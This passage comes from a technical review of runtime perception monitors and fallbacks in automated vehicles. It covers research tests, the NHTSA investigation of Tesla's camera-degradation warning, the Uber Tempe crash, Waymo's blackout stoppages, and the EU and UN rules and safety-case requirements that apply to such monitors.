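- *A traffic light inside the zone, visible to both cameras.* The monitor reported no inconsistency.

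All three answers were correct, which shows that the program follows its rules. The car and the objects stood still, so the test did not test the changing safety zone. The researchers measured no error rates and left the car's reaction for later work. Both channels used the same type of detector, YOLO Nano, and took their distances from the lidar camera, so they could easily make the same errors, which the monitor would not detect.

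Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, moved the idea to a full-size Volkswagen ID.3 and added an anomaly monitor, which looks for scenes unlike the training data. The design has several levels of response:

1. Several machine-learning models process the sensor data in parallel, and the function monitor compares their results inside the safety zone.
2. If one model disagrees with the majority, the system excludes it and continues with the others.
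3. If the anomaly monitor finds something unfamiliar, the car switches to a simpler perception system that groups lidar points and fits basic shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.
4. If necessary, the car makes an emergency stop or a remote operator takes over.

The parking-lot test covered much less. In one scene, the researchers stuck a poster of a car on a box and placed the box on the road. The camera model classified it as a truck and the lidar model did not recognise it as a vehicle, so the function monitor raised an alarm and the test vehicle made an emergency stop. With only two models there was no majority, so the monitor could detect the disagreement but not determine which model to exclude.

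In the other scene, a person lay on the road in front of the car. The anomaly monitor's training data included no such posture, and the monitor raised an alarm and triggered an emergency stop. The researchers then retrained the perception model on images from this encounter and repeated the scene. This time the monitor raised no alarm, and the car made no emergency stop.

They present the second result as an improvement because the perception model now recognised the person. That is reasonable if the planner then brakes for the person or drives around them, but the test did not show that it would. Retraining had removed a safety reaction, and the retrained model was tested only on a scene it had already seen.

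The evaluation consists of these two staged scenes, although the abstract describes "extensive vehicle testing". The scenes show that both monitors can run on a real car and stop it. The researchers did not measure how often the monitors miss errors or raise false alarms, and they say they have not yet validated the switch to the simpler perception system. They plan a quantitative test on public roads.

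*VALISENS* (2025) reports measurements from a physical testbed for a monitor that classifies a camera's condition. The best model was right 97% of the time and took 9 milliseconds per image. The monitor's classes correspond to real losses in detection, since the average precision of a YOLO detector fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened. The tests did not include a vehicle that reacts to the monitor's output.

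### Stopping, slowing or switching

An immediate stop is the easiest fallback to program, but according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), it does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes how, after a stop in a traffic lane, a remote operator may have to choose between leaving the vehicle in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk.

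The running time lost to stopping also depends on when the car may start again. In Guerin and colleagues' pedestrian test, the monitor flagged about 25% of frames. If the car could have resumed as soon as each alarm ended, it would have lost roughly a quarter of its running time instead of 80%. This estimate is rough because a car that stops and starts would record different images, which could change the alarms.

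Slowing down removes much of the danger while keeping the car moving. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens it from about 14 metres to 5. The car still has to detect the obstacle, but it can detect it much later and still stop in time.

Bansal and colleagues compared a full stop with a milder reaction in the CARLA simulator. They hid a parked obstacle from the machine-learning system and used a simple lidar algorithm to detect it. Their earlier design, Perception Simplex, braked to a stop even when the obstacle was in the next lane, and the car got stuck. Their new design also uses the position of the lane markings. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. The car completed the route with the new design.

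The improvement also adds a risk, because the lane information comes from the machine-learning system and may be wrong. If the lane detector and the obstacle detector both fail, and every fault has a 50% chance of passing to the next component, the probability that a fault reaches the planner is 75% without a safety layer, 50% with the old design and 62.5% with the new one, according to the formulas of Bansal and colleagues. If only the obstacle detector fails, both designs block the fault completely. The test took place in clear weather with static obstacles, no other traffic and working sensors, so it provides little evidence about busier conditions.

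Another option is to correct the perception output and keep driving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested this in 54 CARLA scenarios. With perfect perception, the car finished all of them safely, so failures in the other tests came from perception. With learned perception alone it finished 9, and with the correction it finished 42. The method learns from data which true positions could have produced each perception output. In the 12 scenarios that still failed, the true position was outside the learned range. Like monitors that raise alarms, monitors that correct outputs can therefore fail when an error is unlike those in their data.

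A vehicle can also switch to another sensor. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) describes a system that tracks its own position with lidar and switches to radar in dense smoke. It monitors a reconstruction error, smoothed so that brief fluctuations do not cause a switch, and separately checks whether the lidar data are out of date. The reconstruction error triggered the switch in one of two smoke tests, and the age check triggered it in the other. Because the system tracked only its own position, the tests do not show whether radar could replace lidar for detecting pedestrians.

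Systems with several monitors need a rule for combining their responses. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a racing car that always uses the strictest response requested. An emergency stop overrides reduced speed, and reduced speed overrides normal driving. This rule is cautious, but it means a single oversensitive monitor can stop the car.

The timing and manner of a stop also affected safety after a fault in work by Lee and colleagues (2024), cited in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*. With Tsai and Hariri's monitor, whose fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane, 27% of missions were still incomplete, and most of those failed after the fallback had begun.

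Graded fallbacks look better than immediate stops in these tests, but by how much is uncertain. The direct comparison by Bansal and colleagues covers only a few staged situations, and the other studies differ in their monitors, simulators and definitions of success. A fair comparison would run the same perception monitor with each fallback on the same routes, including many on which nothing goes wrong.

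### From simulated faults to real ones

A simulator lets researchers repeat a dangerous situation exactly, with and without a monitor. It also provides the true position of every object, so they can identify every error the monitor misses. But they have to choose the faults themselves.

The test conditions that Guerin and colleagues chose determine the absolute numbers. Eight of 53 runs in the pedestrian test ended in a crash because they corrupted the images and sent a pedestrian into the road. The safety gain of 0.075 applies to that mixture of faults. Converting it to crashes avoided per kilometre would require knowing how often each fault occurs on real roads, and how often a pedestrian steps out at the same time.

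The form of the injected faults also matters. Possenti and colleagues criticise existing fault-injection studies as fragmented and say the field lacks a framework that traces faults from physical causes to their effects on perception. *VALISENS* reports that ageing cameras through repeated heating and cooling caused no significant loss of sharpness or alignment in initial tests. A monitor trained on simulated gradual blurring might therefore learn to detect a fault that this kind of ageing rarely causes.

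Simulated images can introduce errors. The pedestrian detector had learned from real photographs, so it may have made different mistakes on the computer-generated street than it would on a real one. NeuroNCAP reduces this problem by building its images from real recordings, but it still has to generate views that no camera recorded. Weather adds further uncertainty. In tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, performance in artificial fog only weakly predicted performance in real fog.

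Some studies avoid these problems by inserting the perception error directly. Bansal and colleagues, for example, removed the obstacle from the detector's output. This is a sound way to test how the system reacts to a miss, because the cause of the miss does not matter once the planner has the wrong information. But it cannot show whether a monitor would notice a real miss, and the result still depends on the inserted error lasting about as long as real ones do.

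Findings about how a system works carry over from simulators to vehicles better than measured rates do. A single alarm can end a trip in any car programmed to stop permanently when one occurs, and Terrosi and colleagues needed only one example to prove that a monitor's coverage can fall as the network improves. To test whether rates carry over, researchers could create the same fault in both settings, for instance by putting a film of mud on a real camera on a test track and simulating that film on the same route. If the monitor caught a similar share of errors in both, its simulated results for other kinds of dirt would be more credible.

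## Monitors on public roads: missed degradation and unnecessary stops

On public roads, engineers don't choose the faults, and nobody records the true position of every object. Outsiders learn about monitors in service mostly from crash reports, company filings and official investigations, which usually begin after something has gone wrong. These sources document both missed degradation and unnecessary stops. US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's cars fail to warn drivers when the cameras can't see properly. In San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stood at dark traffic lights until a human confirmed that they could go.

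### Tesla's warning for impaired cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is, despite its name, a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor that is meant to recognise when something like glare or dust has impaired the cameras and then warn the driver, who acts as the fallback.

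NHTSA opened investigation PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles, on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a car had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The vehicle estimate covers all cars with FSD, and it grew because it now includes two more model years, not because the problem spread.

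The alleged defect also changed. In 2024, it was a failure of FSD's engineering controls to react appropriately to poor visibility, which could have meant almost any part of the system. Since March 2026, it has been a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, so the investigation is now mainly about the monitor.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD's monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. NHTSA does not say how many crashes fall into each group. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions in which the monitor alerted late or never detected the problem. In each of those, FSD's perception component had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

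### Tesla's update and the nine incidents

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time.

That is a weak result for the update. Tesla's analysis suggests that it might have affected three of the nine incidents, not that it would have prevented them, and that it would have had no effect on the other six. The comparison may also overstate the update's benefit, because NHTSA describes Tesla's updates as responses to known crashes of this kind, and a monitor that engineers have adjusted after studying a crash should do better on that crash than on the next one. Even if the nine incidents were a random sample, three out of nine would be compatible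 with a true share between about 7% and 70%.

When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It is concerned about both the original and the updated versions.

Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results. Even if this is true, the claim does not cover fog or dust.

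### Four intervals in a warning

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, asks Tesla to divide a warning into intervals. For each condition that makes FSD hand over control, and for each level of severity, Tesla has to give the time between:

1. the obstruction coming into view and the system recognising it
2. the system recognising it and deciding whether to stay engaged
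3. the first detection and the alert to the driver
4. the alert and the system disengaging

NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers before FSD disengages, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. For each crash, it asks how many visibility alerts the car gave during that drive and how long before the crash the last one came. A crash counts if FSD was engaged at any point in the 15 seconds before impact, even if it had switched off by the time of the crash.

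The intervals matter because a correct alert can come too late to help. Suppose a car at 108 km/h (30 m/s) approaches a stationary vehicle in a dust cloud. The system takes 1 second to recognise the dust and another half second to alert the driver, who needs 2 seconds to start braking. By then the car has travelled 105 metres. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 64 metres, so the dust has to come into view at least 169 metres before the stationary vehicle. If the alert comes one second before the crash, the car will hit the vehicle before the driver starts braking. That alert would still count as a caught error in a test on recorded data, but its safety gain (SG) on the road would be zero.

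Measuring the intervals separately also helps identify what to fix. A long first interval, between the obstruction coming into view and its detection, means that the monitor is not sensitive enough or that it waits for several bad frames in a row. A long interval between detection and alert means that the monitor works but something after it delays the warning. The first interval will be the hardest to measure because some obstructions have no clear starting point. Fog, unlike a dust cloud with a distinct edge, can thicken over several kilometres.

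The design of Tesla's monitor is not public, but NHTSA's questions give some idea of how it works. NHTSA named two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asked for their training set sizes, classification thresholds, and counts of true and false positives and negatives. These requests suggest that the monitor is a trained classifier with an adjustable cutoff. NHTSA could use the counts to calculate the recall and false-alarm rate on Tesla's test data, though both would depend on how much fog, glare and dust the data contained.

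### A yellow alert without a chime

In the same letter, NHTSA says that a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, as press reports say. It asks for the reasons and for any study of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene. NHTSA has not said that the change contributed to a crash, and the change cannot have contributed to the fatal one, which happened in 2023.

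Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* calls this "softening a warning", which is accurate for a driver who isn't looking at the screen. A quiet alert might still be defensible, because drivers who often hear a chime when nothing is wrong may learn to ignore it, and a quiet false alarm does less harm. By the rule for setting alarm thresholds, less harmful false alarms justify a more sensitive monitor, which could warn earlier. This defence works only if Tesla did make the monitor more sensitive and drivers notice a silent yellow message. NHTSA's request should show whether Tesla tested either.

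NHTSA is also asking Tesla for a list of every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, along with the effect on missed detections. Owners' complaints about phantom braking gave Tesla a reason to make such changes. If Tesla raised a threshold to prevent needless slowdowns, the monitor may also miss more real degradation.

The driver is a less reliable fallback in glare than the design assumes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, driver monitoring through the cabin camera does not activate if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Because people wear sunglasses when the sun is low and bright, the same conditions can impair the road cameras and leave the car unable to check whether the driver is watching the road.

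Drivers who believe that the system can handle any conditions also have little reason to take over when fog appears. NHTSA lists 15 public statements, mostly by Tesla or its chief executive Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. They include claims that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and "can operate in all conditions".

### The dispute over radar

NHTSA has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

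Electrek concludes that the document "almost certainly" shows that radar catches situations cameras miss, and that Tesla knew this. The document's contents are not public, so Electrek is inferring this from the title, which is weak evidence. Electrek also quotes messages in which Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but argued that no such radar existed when Tesla made the switch and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

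Radar would be particularly useful to a degradation monitor. A car with only cameras has to estimate from the impaired images themselves how much it is missing. Radar, which fog barely affects, could show that the cameras had missed a vehicle ahead. But the false echoes that Musk complained of would cause false alarms, unless the radar was good enough to avoid them.

### What crash reports leave out

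The nine incidents show that the alleged failure can happen on real roads in ordinary conditions, and they give some indication of how it happens. They cannot show how often it happens, because when an alert succeeds there is no crash to report.

Crash reports alone don't show what share of dangerous conditions a monitor detects. If every miss ended in a crash, a monitor that missed 9 of 10,000 dangerous spells of glare would produce the same nine crash reports as one that encountered only 9 and missed them all, although the first detected 99.9% of them and the second none. To distinguish the two, NHTSA would need to know how often FSD encounters such conditions. It has asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would give crashes per mile but not the number of encounters with glare, fog or dust.

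The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is reviewing six more recent incidents that may be related.

Outsiders know even less, because much of the evidence is confidential:

- In December 2024, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently, including its assessment of one incident and its analysis of FSD's effectiveness. Tesla argued that disclosure would help competitors.
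- NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version of a later response exists.
- Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 reported incidents, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), sent nine days before the upgrade, covers data on eight.

Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that a federal judge accepted Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions as confidential, in a case brought by the Washington Post. An outsider can't tell whether a car that crashed in fog had the updated monitor without knowing the software version, and may not know there was fog without the narrative. The judge was not persuaded that releasing data on the operational design domain (ODD) would do harm, so some information about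 driving conditions may still become public.

The same problem affects newer crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, used federal filings to identify three more fatal crashes and asked how much the public can learn from redacted records. These crashes cannot simply be added to the nine, because the fact that the system was engaged does not prove that poor visibility or a missing alert contributed.

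### Where the case stands

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 requests to 23 September. The eight include those about the alerts before each crash, the "Radar Saves Us" material and the changes that reduced false braking. Answers about the four intervals, the alert's colour and chime, and the monitor's error counts were still due on 12 August.

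Tesla's answers do not appear to be public. In October 2026, Digital Trends still listed the case as an engineering analysis and reported no outcome. Electrek describes an engineering analysis as the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA has raised concerns about the monitor but has not concluded that it is defective.

### The Uber crash and a delay against false alarms

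On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with one operator on board to supervise. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its software waited one second before reacting to an emergency.

The road was dry and lit, and the system reported no sensor failure. NTSB's report on the crash reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's own data:

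| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detected the pedestrian, as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Lidar detected an unknown, static object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | The label switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | The label changed to "bicycle", soon with a predicted path in the next lane |
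| 1.5 | 70 km/h | The label changed to "other", partly in the car's path, and the car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | The label changed to "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the car began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator took the wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was moving across the road. A consistency check of the kind described earlier might have flagged an object that changed class so often.

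Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it.

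The delay was similar to the rule of waiting for several flagged frames in a row. It was not a perception monitor, because it did not check whether the detector was right.

Removing the delay alone would mainly have sounded the alert a second earlier. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Full braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have needed about 27 metres to stop, so the car would still have hit the pedestrian, but at about 28 km/h instead of 63. Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up would have kept the impact speed above 50 km/h. In any case, Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. If the software could not avoid a collision within its limits, it only sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

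The perception and prediction errors appear to have used up more of the available stopping distance than the delay did. The car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42, even within Uber's braking limits. It did not brake then because the software predicted that the object it had classified as a bicycle would stay in the next lane. These distances assume that the brakes respond at once.

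After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can't prevent the collision. It also put a second operator back in each test car. Much of the NTSB report concerns Uber's poor oversight of its operators. The braking delay was acceptable only if the operator was watching the road, and Uber rarely checked whether operators were doing so.

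### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote human to confirm that it can proceed and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

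Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had few problems with dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service. Its vehicles made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds. More than 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. Waymo knows of two vehicles that first responders moved.

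At two minutes each, those stops add up to at least 53 hours of standing still. Waymo says the total also includes vehicles held up by traffic or by other drivers' erratic behaviour, so confirmation requests did not cause all of the stops. Waymo normally treats its stoppage data as confidential and released these figures as an exception, so we can't tell how many such stops it would have had on an ordinary Saturday.

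A confirmation request resembles a monitor's alarm because the car hands the decision to a human when its own judgement is uncertain. If the signal is dark and it is safe to go, the request works like a false alarm, and the wait is its availability cost (AC). Waymo does not say whether the uncertainty was about what the cameras showed, which would be a perception problem, or about whose turn it was to go. Waymo reports that its cars can confidently recognise dark signals in most contexts, which suggests that perception was not the main difficulty.

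The outage exposes a cost that tests with a single car miss. Waymo's *Advice, not control* puts the number of remote assistance agents on duty at about 70 worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for every 43 vehicles, which works as long as the vehicles need help at different times. When a blackout affects hundreds of them at once, the waiting time can rise suddenly. Let N be the number of vehicles in the blackout, C the number of requests the agents can answer per minute, and Z the minutes each vehicle drives between requests. Once the agents are fully occupied, the average time from request to answer is

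wait ≈ N/C − Z

Suppose 800 vehicles are in the area and 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 requests a minute. If each vehicle sends a request every ten minutes, about 80 arrive a minute and nobody waits long. If each vehicle reaches a new dark signal every two minutes and sends a request each time, the average wait is 800/140 − 2, or about 3.7 minutes. The 30 seconds and the request rates are invented, but the pattern fits an outage that caused few problems for hours and then a backlog.

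Waiting vehicles can also block each other, as some robotaxis did in San Francisco, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing them may require moving certain vehicles first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each one separately.

The usual threshold calculation assumes that every false alarm does the same amount of harm, but here the harm from one more request depended on how many other vehicles were sending them. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its larger fleet. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that vehicles there need to request confirmation less often, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly.

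Telling the vehicles about the outage is a sensible remedy. A signal that looks dark during a blackout almost certainly is dark, so the same camera image justifies more confidence. The remaining risk is that a vehicle will go ahead where a human agent would have told it to wait. Outsiders would need to know how often agents answered "no" to judge that risk, but Waymo's accounts of the outage don't include that figure.

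### Remote assistance and disengagement figures

No published figure shows how often robotaxis request help. In February 2026 the office of US senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox for this number. All seven refused to give it, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

They were more open about communication delays, reporting average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds and worst cases of up to 500. The Senate office treats these differences as a safety concern, which they would be if a moving car needed an answer to avoid a crash. But a quarter of a second hardly matters for a car stopped at a dark traffic signal, and in San Francisco the important delay was the wait for an agent to become available.

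A remote answer can also be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo vehicle that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies had assured the office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Aurora, for instance, wrote in a letter released by the office that its trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. A vehicle can reject advice that conflicts with what it perceives, but if it asked for help because its perception was uncertain, it has less to check the advice against. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who sees the outage as a reason to regulate remote assistance.

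Even a complete count of stops would be of little use for assessing perception monitors unless it separated the causes. A robotaxi may stop because its software has low confidence in what the sensors detect, because it is stuck behind another car, or because it has lost its connection to remote staff. In December, some of Waymo's vehicles pulled over on the company's instructions.

Disengagement counts have the same weakness. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving, and California has required companies that test automated cars to report them. The term can cover many different events. In Uber's test cars, according to the NTSB, an operator could disengage the system by braking, steering, accelerating, pressing a button or unfastening the seat belt. The system also disengaged itself when the car left the mapped area, when it had trouble recording data, or when a sensor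 failed, which is the only one of these events that resembles a perception monitor's alarm.

A low disengagement count isn't necessarily a good sign either. In Tempe, the software misjudged the pedestrian for more than four seconds and disengaged only when the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the impact.

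## What regulations and safety cases require of a monitor

Under EU type approval, a manufacturer must show an authority that a vehicle model is safe enough before the authority approves it for sale. The rules require automated vehicles to check their own sensing, but they set few numerical standards for how well those checks must work. In the US, NHTSA is examining Tesla's monitor after crashes.

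### Self-checks during lane keeping

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping. The car drives itself at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, and the driver has to take over on request. Three of the duties amount to runtime monitoring:

- The system must continuously check itself for failures and check its detection range, the distance at which it can reliably recognise a target.
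- It must keep its speed within what the sensors and the surroundings currently allow.
- It must ask the driver to take over when it meets a situation it cannot handle, which may include bad weather or missing lane markings. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, such as stopping.

One self-check suggested in the regulation is to confirm that the system has detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range since the car started. This could reveal a dirty or misaligned sensor but would not reveal a misperception, because a car that has detected a distant lorry can still miss a motorcyclist nearby.

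### Driverless vehicles in the EU

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which applies to vehicles with no driver to take over, such as shuttles on fixed routes, effectively requires an ODD monitor. The vehicle must recognise rain, snow, fog, light level, time of day, lane markings and road type, and it must anticipate leaving its ODD. At the boundary it must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². It may move off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

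The vehicle must also diagnose its own faults, but it has no equally explicit duty to notice when working sensors and software have missed a pedestrian. The Commission treats false and missed detections as a matter of "operational safety", which the manufacturer must ensure by whatever means it chooses, such as a monitor or a second sensor channel.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds rules for automated valet parking, including one for false alarms. If a car appears to leave its ODD, for instance because of a brief positioning error, but then confirms that it is still inside, it may continue at once. That is reasonable in a car park, where these systems are limited to 30 km/h. On a motorway, waiting for confirmation could use up the time needed for the fallback.

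### The new UN regulation

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules consist of two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties.

UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, and it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. The regulation will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

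The other text, Global Technical Regulation 26, also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. China, the EU and the United States were among those that voted for it on 24 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' collection of meeting reports, *ADS* (2026). Each country still has to decide whether to adopt it into national law. The law firm Sidley, in its analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), considers it almost certain that the United States will not.

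Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Governments are still working out how to apply the texts. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of October 2026 papers include a British list of inconsistencies, among them requirements with no provision for assessing them. Japan has asked for a review of end-to-end systems, some of which may not produce a list of objects for a monitor to check.

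### Which duties an authority can test

Authorities can test some duties directly. The EU rules require a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. An authority can stage this on a track with a dummy, and a vehicle that doesn't detect the dummy will fail. The authority also has to simulate faults in individual units to check how the vehicle reacts, and to test situations such as a hard-to-detect object or the edge of the ODD.

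These tests show whether the whole vehicle can handle chosen situations, but not how often its monitor misses an error. If the detector works during the test, the vehicle may pass without its monitor ever having to react.

The general requirements of Regulation 157 and the performance requirements in the EU rules set no limit on the rate of missed errors or false alarms. According to Sidley, the draft global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. The closest thing to a limit is an acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation (one per ten million hours), suggested in a footnote in the EU rules. That criterion applies to the whole driving system, and the manufacturer may justify a different measure.

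The rules limit false alarms only through general duties, such as avoiding disruption to traffic. But false alarms leave better evidence than missed errors. An EU driverless vehicle must record every risk-minimising stop and the reason for it, so an authority could count needless stops. The record need not include a missed error that leads to no collision or emergency manoeuvre.

### Broken parts and performance limits

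Industry standards specify some of what the regulations leave open. ISO 26262 covers hardware and software malfunctions, while the other three standards below also cover errors that occur when a system works as designed.

| Standard | What it asks, in plain terms |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What happens if a part breaks or the software has a bug, and does the vehicle detect it and stay safe? |
| ISO 21448 | Which conditions make a working system behave dangerously, and is the remaining risk acceptable? |
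| ISO/PAS 8800 | Are the training and test data adequate, how could the AI model's errors cause harm, and how will developers notice if its performance declines in use? |
| UL 4600 | Does a complete safety case support the claim that the vehicle is safe, and do measurements in service still support it? |

If the camera works but the detector misses a cyclist in low sun, engineers following ISO 21448 would identify low sun as a triggering condition, then improve the detector, restrict the operational design domain (ODD) or add a monitor. They would also have to look for dangerous conditions nobody has thought of. A monitor needs to be analysed for both hardware faults and errors of this kind, because its computer can break and it can also give wrong outputs when the computer is working.

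ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for detecting hardware faults. The strictest allows at most 1% of the failure rate of safety-related hardware to come from single faults that no safeguard covers. Engineers can estimate this share because they can list the ways a chip or cable fails and look up how often each occurs. Nobody has such a list for misperceptions, which is probably why the other three standards set no comparable figure for perception monitors.

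### Two roles in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough under stated assumptions. It divides a broad claim, such as "the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk", into narrower ones that engineers can support with tests or analysis. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a valid safety case among the draft's requirements. The stopped-car estimate by Salvi, Weiss and Trapp is a small argument of this kind.

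A monitor can appear in the argument as a way to reduce the estimated risk. Suppose hazardous misperceptions occur once in 1,000 hours, and one in 100 would kill someone if nothing intervened. That makes 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour. If the manufacturer allows perception errors a tenth of the EU's indicative figure, the target is 10⁻⁸, so the monitor may miss at most one hazardous error in 1,000:

10⁻³ × 10⁻² × miss rate ≤ 10⁻⁸, so miss rate ≤ 0.001

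The inputs are invented, but any manufacturer that relies on a monitor in this way has to know how often its own detector makes hazardous errors, how many of those errors the monitor misses, and whether the fallback works in time when the monitor catches one. A mistake in any of these inputs changes the result in proportion.

The alternative is to use the monitor to check an assumption, such as "the vehicle stays inside its ODD". The manufacturer then argues from tests that the vehicle is safe enough when, for example, visibility is above 100 metres, and the monitor only has to recognise when visibility falls below that. This is easier to support because engineers can check the monitor against a visibility meter, without knowing whether the detector was right. They can also produce fog in a test hall or wait for it, but they cannot produce natural misperceptions on demand. The evidence for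 the monitor also doesn't depend on which version of the detector is installed.

The monitor can often be less accurate too. Suppose fog makes visibility too low for 1% of driving time, the monitor misses it 10% of the time, and driving in it is 20 times as dangerous as driving inside the ODD. The missed fog then adds 0.01 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.02, or about 2%, to the risk. A 10% miss rate would be acceptable here, though it is 100 times the limit in the previous example. If driving in the fog were 1,000 times as dangerous, the same miss rate would double the risk.

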